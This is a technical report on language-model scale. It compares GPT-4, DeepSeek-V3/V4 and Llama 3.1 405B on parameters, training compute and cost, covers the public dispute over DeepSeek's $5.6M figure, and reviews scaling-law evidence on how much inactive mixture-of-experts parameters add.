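Most people quote GPT-4's total parameter count. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, uses it to say that models grew tenfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and as his baseline for judging later models. Training compute grew 69-fold between the two models, about seven times as much as total parameters. This is roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that compute usually grew around 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation before GPT-5.

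Nearly all of the growth in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from training on more text. This partly corrected a shortage of training data in GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, far below the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. By their rule, a dense model trained with GPT-4's compute would have had about 420 billion parameters and used 8.5 trillion tokens. GPT-4 used about a third fewer parameters than this dense model on each token but had more than four times as many in total.

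The increase in compute does not depend much on the disputed details. Estimates from the hardware alone range from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 58 to 107 times GPT-3's compute. The increase in total parameters would fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 6 if Semafor's figure of one trillion were correct. The increase in active parameters is the least certain, since it would be at least a factor of 2.5 if Hotz's version is read literally, with two parts active.

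## What did DeepSeek-V3 cost to train, compared with dense frontier models?

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.66 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released five months earlier, took about 11 times as many operations and ten times as many chip-hours, although it has 60% as many total parameters. The two models predict ordinary text almost equally well, and DeepSeek-V3 does better on most tests of mathematics and code. The widely quoted figure of about $6 million is credible for the final training run, but DeepSeek spent far more on developing the model.

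### The design and what each choice saves

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's dimensions, the amount of training text and the chip time, none of which OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. The first three of the model's 61 layers have an ordinary feed-forward block. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight for each token. Each expert has 44 million parameters, a quarter as many as an expert in one layer of Mixtral.

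With the layer-by-layer dimensions in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), both parameter counts can be rebuilt:

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Held in memory | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 256 × 2.55 = 653.9 billion | 8 × 2.55 = 20.4 billion |
| Shared experts | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Feed-forward blocks in the first three layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
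| Attention | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Token tables | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Sum | 671 billion | 37.6 billion |

DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters. They total 36.6 billion without the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors by lookup rather than multiplication. The routed experts contain 97% of all parameters but only a little over half of the active ones.

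The sparse experts reduce the arithmetic needed for training. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same text, 18 times as many as V3. The other choices save resources other than arithmetic, and some save nothing during training.

V3's form of attention saves memory when the model is running but does little to reduce the cost of training. A transformer keeps a record of earlier tokens so that it does not have to process them again, and V3 stores this record in compressed form. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a size of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

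The 8-bit number format saves chip time and halves the space needed to store the numbers. DeepSeek kept 16 bits or more for the parts sensitive to rounding, including attention, the routers and the token tables. Before the main run, it tested the format on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek also added a small module that learns to predict the token after next, so the model learns more from each piece of text. The module has its own layer and uses the output table a second time, which adds about 4% to the training arithmetic. Developers can discard the module after training. The count of 671 billion parameters excludes it, which is why some sources give V3's size as 685 billion.

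Finally, much of the engineering went into moving data between chips. In a dense model, extra parameters require more chips to hold them, but they also add arithmetic that keeps those chips busy. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how a sparse model still needs the chips for memory but does much less arithmetic per token, so the chips can easily sit idle waiting for data. This was a bigger problem for DeepSeek because it trained on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China under US export rules. The H800 matches the H100's speed in the arithmetic used for training but has slower links to other chips.

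Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates how long moving data between servers could have taken. It assumes that each token's vector, at 16 bits per number, travels to eight experts in each of 58 layers, always over the slower network between servers. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 10²⁰ bytes, which the cluster would have needed 11 days to move. This covers only the trip to the experts in the forward pass. Adding the return trip and the backward pass could bring the total to more than the 55 days that the whole run took.

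To limit communication delays, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, sent vectors to the experts in 8-bit precision, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. It also scheduled the work so that the chips compute on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. Without that overlap, communication would have taken about as long as computation, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

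### Checking the compute against the chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that training on texts of 4,096 tokens takes 250 billion operations per token when attention is included, compared with 222 billion under the rule. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Dividing the total operations by this gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. The H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so utilisation was 35%, or 39% if attention operations are counted. Zhao and colleagues measured 38.9% on the cluster, which matches the figure with attention. They also recorded a speed of 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours on 2,048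 chips.

Epoch AI estimated utilisation at only 23%. It divided by the chips' peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice the 16-bit peak, and assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. With the correct version, V3's utilisation is 17% of the 8-bit peak. This is arguably the better measure of how well DeepSeek used the hardware, because it did most of its multiplications in 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is the one to compare with other developers' runs.

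All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the account is consistent. Understating the chip-hours alone would have made the implied utilisation suspiciously high, but understating the hours and the tokens in the same proportion would have left it unchanged. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, pointed out at the time that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. Still, 14.8 trillion tokens is an ordinary amount for a model of that date. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs and thought the run was, if anything, expensive for so little computation.

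### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute for the 405-billion-parameter model as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the speed as 3.8 to 4.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each of up to 16,384 H100s. The token and chip-hour figures below are calculated from these numbers by division, using a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama relative to V3 |
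|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion | 0.6 |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11.6 |
| Chip-hours | 26 million | 2.66 million | 9.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama but took far less compute to train. Zhao and colleagues estimate that Llama uses 2,448 billion operations per token when attention is included, which lowers the ratio of Llama's training compute to DeepSeek-V3's from 11.6 to about 10.3. Measuring scale by total parameters would suggest that pretraining grew by two thirds in the five months between the models, although compute fell by more than 90%.

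V3 also used less compute than GPT-4. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, its training took 6.7 times as many operations as V3's, with 2.7 times as many total parameters, 7.5 times as many active parameters and slightly fewer tokens.

DeepSeek tested both base models, meaning the models before any post-training, under the same conditions. Some of the results are:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
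|---|---|---|
| Pile, text prediction (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| MATH, competition problems | 49.0 | 61.6 |

The Pile is a public collection of mostly English text. Llama was 1% better on it in bits per byte, a form of pretraining loss that allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. V3 led by up to 13 points on exams, code and mathematics. The chat versions are harder to compare because DeepSeek post-trained V3 partly on answers from one of its R1 reasoning models, which gave V3 an advantage in mathematics unrelated to its pretraining.

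### How much of the saving came from sparsity?

The tenfold saving in chip-hours came almost entirely from doing fewer operations. DeepSeek's chips did useful arithmetic at about the same speed as Meta's, 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each with attention included, even though DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers and Meta used 16-bit ones. The 8-bit format should have made DeepSeek's chips up to twice as fast, but the time spent moving tokens between experts cancelled that advantage.

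The number format and the engineering still mattered. Without 8-bit arithmetic, or without the overlap between computation and communication, the run might have taken up to twice as long. These measures left the number of operations unchanged, but they kept most of the saving in operations from being lost to idle chip time. A dense model of V3's total size, trained at Meta's speed, would have needed about 41 million chip-hours. V3 took 15 times fewer, close to the 18-fold saving in arithmetic.

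It is harder to explain how V3, with 37 billion active parameters, could match Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B, a dense model, took about twice V3's compute to train but scores well below it. Epoch attributes the difference to V3's better design and, with less confidence, to better data. DeepSeek's own tests help to separate the possible causes because they include Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model that needs less than a fifth of the arithmetic per token that Llama 3.1 405B does. Qwen also beat the 405B model on MMLU-Pro (scoring 58.3) and MATH (54.4), but was far behind it on the Pile, with 0.638 bits per byte.

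Qwen, a dense model, beat Llama on exams and mathematics at a much lower cost, but did not match it at predicting text. Sparsity cannot explain Qwen's lead in those subjects, which suggests that training data also explains much of V3's lead over Llama there. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text since its previous model, V2, but did not publish the proportions. V3's text prediction is a better sign of what sparsity contributed. V2, also a sparse model, had 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion and did better than Qwen on the Pile (0.606), but worse on MMLU and MATH.

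Meta's experiments also show that a little well-chosen data can raise test scores. When Meta added practice questions from two mathematics tests to the last stage of training, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved, so the effect may shrink as models get better, and it is not known how much V3 would gain.

DeepSeek's smaller design changes had little effect on the loss. It tried them on a sparse model with 229 billion parameters:

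- Predicting the token after next lowered the score on the Pile from 0.658 to 0.657, while HumanEval rose from 44.5 to 53.7.
- Balancing the experts with an adjustable bias instead of a penalty lowered the Pile score from 0.656 to 0.652, and HumanEval rose from 40.2 to 46.3.

Both changes lowered MMLU by about a point, so they helped with some skills and not with others.

Some of V3's ability may also have come from other companies' compute. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had collected them by accident while gathering text from the web. This amounts to a mild form of distillation, and V3's total does not include the cost of producing those answers.

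DeepSeek did not train a dense model on the same data, so the effects of sparsity, data and engineering cannot be separated exactly. Sparsity probably accounts for most of the 11-fold saving in operations at equal text prediction, and data for much of the lead on exams and mathematics. The 8-bit format and the engineering probably turned the saving in operations into a similar saving in chip time.

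### What the $5.576 million covers

The dollar figure is a number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The second stage prepared the model for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Based on the batch sizes in the report, it covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, but took 4% of the GPU hours. Each token took about five times as much GPU time as in the main stage, largely because attention requires much more arithmetic on long texts.

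DeepSeek stated next to the table that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design and the data. It also excludes staff, data collection, and any runs that DeepSeek abandoned before the final one. During the final run, DeepSeek never had to go back to a saved copy. The 5,000 hours of post-training do not seem to include building the R1 model whose answers DeepSeek used.

The $5.576 million figure is based on a rental price, but DeepSeek ran its own data centres. Amodei's round figure of $1 billion for 50,000 chips of this generation implies that buying the 2,048 used for the run cost about $40 million. Charging all of that to one model would be wrong, because the run occupied the chips for less than two months. The machines last for years, so a rental price is a reasonable way to share out their cost.

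The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's cost is with other developers' final training runs. At the same $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B's chip time would have cost about $53 million. The reported figure for GPT-4 was $63 million, at $1 an hour for an older chip. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a tenth as much. The saving looks like a hundredfold or more only when people compare the cost of one run with an American company's entire budget.

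### The dispute of January 2025

Few people outside the field noticed the figure DeepSeek published in December 2024 until the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and NVIDIA lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if good models were this cheap.

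In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million figure wrong and likened it to quoting the price of one part as that of a whole product. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 each of H800s and H100s. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. If their chip estimate is right, V3's final training run used about 4% of the available chips for 54 days.

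Patel and colleagues gave little evidence that outsiders could check for their figure of 50,000 chips, and Amodei warned that it might not be true when he repeated it. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network they built for V3 could in principle link 16,384 chips but that regulation had limited them to just over 2,000. This describes a single cluster, so DeepSeek could still have had tens of thousands of chips elsewhere. The size of DeepSeek's fleet does not affect whether the final run took 2.8 million GPU hours. Patel and colleagues were disputing how people interpreted the reported cost, which DeepSeek had never presented as the cost of developing the model.

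Gregory Allen made the same point in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and that comparing it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies require was unfair. He also said that it excluded post-training, but this was slightly mistaken, since the table lists post-training at $10,000.

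Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, accepted the $6 million and argued that it was unremarkable. His reasoning went as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about four each year. A model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore have become three to four times cheaper by the time of V3.
2. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount equivalent to about half the compute.
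3. A saving of about eightfold would therefore have been normal.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so V3's actual saving was no greater than that. V3 was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's argument holds up reasonably well, but its inputs are imprecise. If "a few" means between two and five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much to train as V3. Amodei put V3 only seven to ten months behind the American models, which implies a 2.2- to 3.2-fold drop in cost if costs fall fourfold a year. Doubling that to account for V3's lower quality gives an expected drop of 4.5- to 6.3-fold, which is less than his eightfold figure but within the actual range of 3.6 to 9.

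Amodei's argument depends heavily on his claim that V3 was a factor of two worse. If the models were equal, V3 was probably ahead of the trend. DeepSeek's tests of the chat models partly support the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8% of the real-world programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3, and it also led on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But V3 was well ahead in mathematics, and it beat GPT-4o on most of the tests. Amodei was also not a neutral judge, since he headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

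His figures help explain why V3's saving over Llama looks so large. A trend of fourfold a year would give less than a twofold saving in five months, far below V3's 11-fold. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stronger than Llama 3.1 405B and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, probably no more than Llama did. Meta's dense model was therefore expensive for its level of ability even when it was new, which accounts for part of V3's advantage over it.

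A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong copy of Amodei's essay, asked how NVIDIA could expect such large revenues if a model near the frontier cost only tens of millions of dollars to train. The essay answers much of this question. Developers have many more chips than they use for any one released model, and they use the rest for research and for larger models that are not ready yet. Amodei also expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, so cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips.

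Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 took about $1 million of chip time, and DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000. DeepSeek's figure is about 5% of the cost of V3, well below the 20% share for R1's post-training in the estimate that Erben and colleagues cited.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released two successors to V3 on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. V4-Pro is much larger than V3, and V4-Flash is smaller. The training compute estimates below apply the 6ND rule to the parameter and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

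| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity factor | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training compute tripled from V3 to V4-Pro because training tokens grew 2.2-fold and active parameters rose modestly. The extra tokens account for more than two thirds of that growth. Nearly all the new parameters are in the experts. Each layer has 384 routed experts instead of 256, and each expert is 50% wider, but each token uses six routed experts instead of eight.

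V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, yet its pretraining took a quarter as many operations. Its estimated compute is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the estimate leaves out attention and post-training, which could push the total above the threshold.

V4-Flash gives some idea of how much DeepSeek gained without making its models bigger or much sparser. DeepSeek compared it with V3.2, an updated version of V3. The unofficial comparison *DeepSeek V4* reports that V3.2 had trained on about 0.95 trillion more tokens than V3. V4-Flash has well under half as many parameters as V3.2, whether total or active, and took about 30% less compute to train, but its base model scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. V3.2 stayed ahead on MATH and on BigCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek credits better data, changes to the architecture and improvements in training.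 V4-Flash also trained on twice as much text, so using more of the compute on data and less on parameters may have helped too.

V4-Pro's biggest gains over V4-Flash were in factual recall. It scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, against 30.1 for V4-Flash. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, the two were within a point of each other. They trained on similar amounts of text, but V4-Pro has more active and more inactive parameters, so the comparison cannot show which kind made the difference.

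Training at this scale also became harder. V3's run had needed no restarts, but the loss jumped suddenly and repeatedly while DeepSeek was training V4. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Two remedies worked, though DeepSeek could not fully explain why. One was to cap the extreme values. The other was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, but DeepSeek used it only after a jump in the loss, so it added little to the total training time.

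## How much do inactive parameters add to a model's ability?

Inactive parameters add a good deal to a model's ability, though less than the same number of active ones would. Given the same training text, an MoE model does about as well as a dense model whose size lies between its active and total parameter counts, probably nearer the total. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, plausible estimates of the equivalent dense size range from about 120 billion to just under 400 billion. The benefit seems larger for recalling facts than for some kinds of reasoning, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than the popularity of the claim suggests. Most of the controlled experiments used at most a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, and they don't establish how the benefit changes with scale.

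### The geometric-mean rule

A common rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two counts:

dense equivalent ≈ √(active × total).

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives √(37 × 671) = 158 billion parameters. It gives 25 billion for Mixtral 8x7B and, based on the leaked figures, 712 billion for GPT-4.

The rule is a special case of a more general formula,

dense equivalent = active¹⁻ʷ × totalʷ,

where w is the weight on total parameters. If inactive parameters were worthless, w would be 0, and if they were as good as active ones, it would be 1. The geometric mean sets w at one half. It is practitioners' folklore, and no theory requires that particular value.

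The weight on total parameters, w, affects whether models appear to have grown after GPT-4. The geometric mean makes Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, equivalent to a dense model with 540 billion parameters, a quarter smaller than GPT-4. But Kimi K3 has more total parameters than GPT-4 and fewer active ones, so it ranks as the larger model if w exceeds 0.7.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) contains an indirect test of the rule. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to tell whether a statement is true. Within a family of dense models, the probe's error falls steadily as the models get larger, so the error on an MoE model shows what size of dense model the MoE model resembles.

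| Model | Probe error | Dense trend at active size | Dense trend at total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.089 (3 billion) | 0.028 (34.7 billion) |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.131 (4 billion) | 0.056 (25.8 billion) |

If the trend is a straight line on logarithmic scales, the two models are equivalent to dense models of about 13 and 15 billion parameters, whereas the geometric mean gives 10 billion for both. The implied weights are 0.61 and 0.72, but they come from only two models and one rather unusual skill.

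The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B also suggests that the rule's estimate is too low. The two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens, and Llama was only 1% better at predicting the Pile. On that test alone, V3 performs like a dense model with slightly under 405 billion parameters, which puts w at roughly 0.8. However, V3 also had a newer design and different training data, so its inactive parameters can't fully explain the result.

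### Why the gains first seemed to fade with scale

Cleaner evidence comes from researchers who train many small models and fit a scaling law to the results. They usually start from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for dense models and alter the term for model size. *SMELT* (2026), a study of MoE models that reuse their layers, describes how successive groups made that term depend on the number of experts, then on their granularity, and then on sparsity. In outline, the formula becomes

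L = E + A(r)/Nᵃ + K/Dᶜ,

where r is whichever property of the routing the researchers varied.

How the benefit of inactive parameters changes with scale depends on whether r affects only the constant A or also the exponent a. If adding experts only lowers A, an MoE model performs as well as a dense model whose parameter count is a fixed multiple of the MoE model's active parameters, at any scale. If adding experts also changes the exponent, that multiple grows or shrinks as models get bigger. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

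In the first large study, Clark and colleagues (2022) related loss to model size and the number of experts. They found that MoE models generally beat dense ones, but that the advantage shrank as the underlying model grew. Taken at face value, this meant that sparsity would matter little for the largest models.

In 2024, Krajewski and colleagues disputed that conclusion. As Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, recount, they attributed the diminishing returns partly to two features of the earlier experiments:

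- **A fixed number of training tokens.** Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the larger ones were increasingly short of data. The problem is probably worse for a sparse model, because each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, an expert sees about a 64th of the text, however large it is.
- **A fixed expert size.** Each expert was as large as the dense block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues varied the granularity as well, which allowed many small experts in place of a few large ones.

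Researchers found that MoE models could outperform dense ones at any compute budget when larger models were trained for longer and granularity could be chosen freely.

Changing the granularity doesn't have to change the amount of arithmetic. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), if each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense block, the router must pick four experts per token to match the dense block's arithmetic. Researchers can then add experts to the pool with almost no extra computation and attribute any improvement to the inactive parameters.

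According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), Zoph and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of sparsity dropped sharply beyond 256 experts. DeepSeek V4-Pro now has 384 routed experts in each layer, though each is much smaller relative to the model than experts were in 2022.

### Parameters against operations

Abnar and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, with between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive. Sparser models reached a lower loss at every budget. The loss fell with sparsity at about the same rate each time, so the benefit did not appear to shrink as compute grew. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, which left compute for more training tokens.

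Their fitted law is

L = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ + c·(1 − S)⁰·¹⁷ + d/((1 − S)⁰·¹⁶ · N⁰·¹⁶) + e,

where N is the total parameter count, D the number of tokens and S the share of experts that are inactive. (The published version writes the third term as a division with a negative exponent, which is equivalent.) The formula is easier to read after two observations. The quantity 1 − S is roughly the active share of the parameters, so (1 − S) × N is roughly the active parameter count, and the fourth term is a penalty for having too few active parameters. The third term depends on sparsity alone. With c = 0.46, it falls from 0.46 for a dense model to 0.33 for a model that uses an eighth of its experts.

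That reduction of 0.13 in loss is the same at every model size, but larger dense models need a greater increase in size to match it, because they improve more slowly as they grow. The table applies the published coefficients to models with a sparsity factor of 8, trained on the same text as the dense models.

| Active parameters | Total parameters | Dense equivalent from the fitted law | Geometric mean |
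|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.8 billion | 0.39 billion | 0.28 billion |
| 1 billion | 8 billion | 4.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 10 billion | 80 billion | 97 billion | 28 billion |

The dense equivalent rises from 3.9 times the active parameters in the first row to 9.7 times in the last. A constant improvement in loss can therefore amount to a growing gain in size or compute.

The last row also shows where the law breaks down. It implies that an 80-billion-parameter MoE model beats a dense model with 80 billion parameters on the same data, even though the dense model uses eight times as many parameters per token. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives a dense equivalent of about 2.6 trillion parameters, almost four times V3's total. Neither result is believable, and both cases lie far outside the range of the experiments, since 10²¹ operations at 20 tokens per parameter would give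 a dense model of only 3 billion parameters. Even within that range, the law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it but only 68% in a test on models with 98% sparsity.

### Comparing models at equal compute

Many later studies compare models at equal compute and let the amount of data vary. In 2025, Tian and colleagues, who worked on the Chinese Ling models, introduced efficiency leverage, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 4 means the MoE model needs a quarter of the compute. They fitted leverage as a function of the share of experts activated, the granularity and the compute budget.

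Efficiency leverage compares models trained on different amounts of text, so it does not measure what the inactive parameters add when the data are held equal. The Ling team's report *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes nearly a thousand training experiments with up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. For any given compute budget, the best MoE model did less arithmetic per token than the best dense model and trained on more text. Part of its advantage therefore came from the extra text, and a developer needs enough text to get that part.

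*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares MoE and dense models with the same total parameters and the same training compute. If the MoE model does a fifth of the arithmetic per token, it trains on five times as many tokens. An MoE model can outperform a dense one under these conditions, which is useful to know for developers with a fixed amount of memory. But this doesn't show that inactive parameters are worth as much as active ones, because the MoE model also trains on more data.

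Repeating training text is a poor substitute for adding new text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when they train repeatedly on the same passages: they learn the passages themselves at the expense of predicting new text. Its largest models had 8.5 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active. If the effect persists at larger scale, experiments with plentiful new text will overstate the benefit of sparsity for developers who are running out of new text, as OpenAI apparently was when it trained GPT-4.

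### The limits on sparsity

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) tested whether sparser models always reach a lower loss for the same compute, which would be a reason for developers to make them as sparse as possible. The tests, done at Amazon, used models of up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, their fitted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest design they considered. In that design 98.5% of the parameters were inactive, a sparsity factor of 67, which is about twice that of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

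Sarkar and colleagues found an optimal sparsity only when they fixed the hardware. With four servers of NVIDIA's B200 chips for five days, designs with more than 96% of their parameters inactive (a sparsity factor above 25) could not complete enough operations. The best feasible design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest one's. They checked their method's rankings in training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters. When they compared the models at equal hardware use instead of equal operations, the ranking by loss reversed.

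*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) separates the two effects in one equation:

MoE chip-hours ÷ dense chip-hours = (MoE operations ÷ dense operations) × (dense speed ÷ MoE speed).

If an MoE model needs half as many operations as a dense model, but each chip performs only half as many useful operations per second, the MoE model saves no chip time. DeepSeek avoided this problem with V3 by using 8-bit arithmetic and careful engineering.

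Memory also limits how many experts are worth adding. In 2025, Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a joint scaling law for dense and MoE models, based on active parameters, tokens and the number of experts. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, adding experts lowered the loss for the same arithmetic per token but required more memory, so the best number of experts depended on how much memory was available. Abnar and colleagues also found that a moderate level of sparsity was best when the total parameter count was fixed, although models with fewer than about 500 million parameters usually did best with no sparsity.

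### What small experiments can predict

Whether the gains from sparsity fade or grow depends heavily on the experimental setup. They faded when researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens, but held up or grew when researchers adjusted the number of tokens and the granularity to each model. The second setup is closer to the practice of frontier developers, who train larger models on more text, so a growing gain in compute terms is more plausible than a shrinking one.

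The size of the gain at larger scales is much less certain. GPT-4's reported training compute is 22,000 times the largest budget that Abnar and colleagues used, and DeepSeek-V3's is 1,000 times the budget in Sarkar and colleagues' example. When a fit is extrapolated that far, a small difference in its exponent makes a large difference in the result, as the absurd dense equivalent for V3 shows.

A gain that depends on scale also has no single value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which an MoE design saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Tests on small models would show almost no progress, while a comparison of frontier models would show a fourfold improvement, part of which appeared only because developers had scaled up. This makes it harder to separate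 growth in compute from growth in efficiency.

### Do extra experts help recall more than reasoning?

The pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, and inactive parameters may help with some kinds more than others. They plausibly help most with recalling facts, because the extra experts can store facts and the router can send a token to the experts that hold the relevant ones. Multi-step reasoning depends more on how much computation the model performs, which extra experts do not increase.

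*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how many obscure facts models could recall. Among MoE models, the total parameter count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for 41%, which is good evidence that inactive parameters store facts. The study distinguishes storing facts from procedural skill. Developers can fit procedural skill into ever smaller models, but the study found no improvement over time in how many facts a model of a given size could hold. These results do not show that inactive parameters help less with reasoning, because that would require testing both abilities in the same models.

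Jelassi and colleagues made that comparison in a 2024 paper, *Mixture of Parrots*. As Abnar and colleagues summarise it, performance on memorisation tasks kept improving as the number of experts grew, while reasoning performance levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total parameters. Those dense models are a demanding standard because they perform several times as much arithmetic on each token. The result shows that inactive parameters help less with reasoning than active ones do, but they may still help somewhat.

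Abnar and colleagues instead compared dense and sparse models with the same pretraining loss. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, sparsity made no clear difference. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage given to the model, the sparser models did slightly worse. They suggested that sparse models may do too little computation per token for such tasks, but said this needed further analysis.

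These results support only half of the popular view. If extra experts especially improved recall, a sparse model should answer questions about the world better than a dense model with the same loss, but it did not. The models were small, though, and the knowledge tests included school science questions, which require more than recall. A test of obscure facts might have shown a difference.

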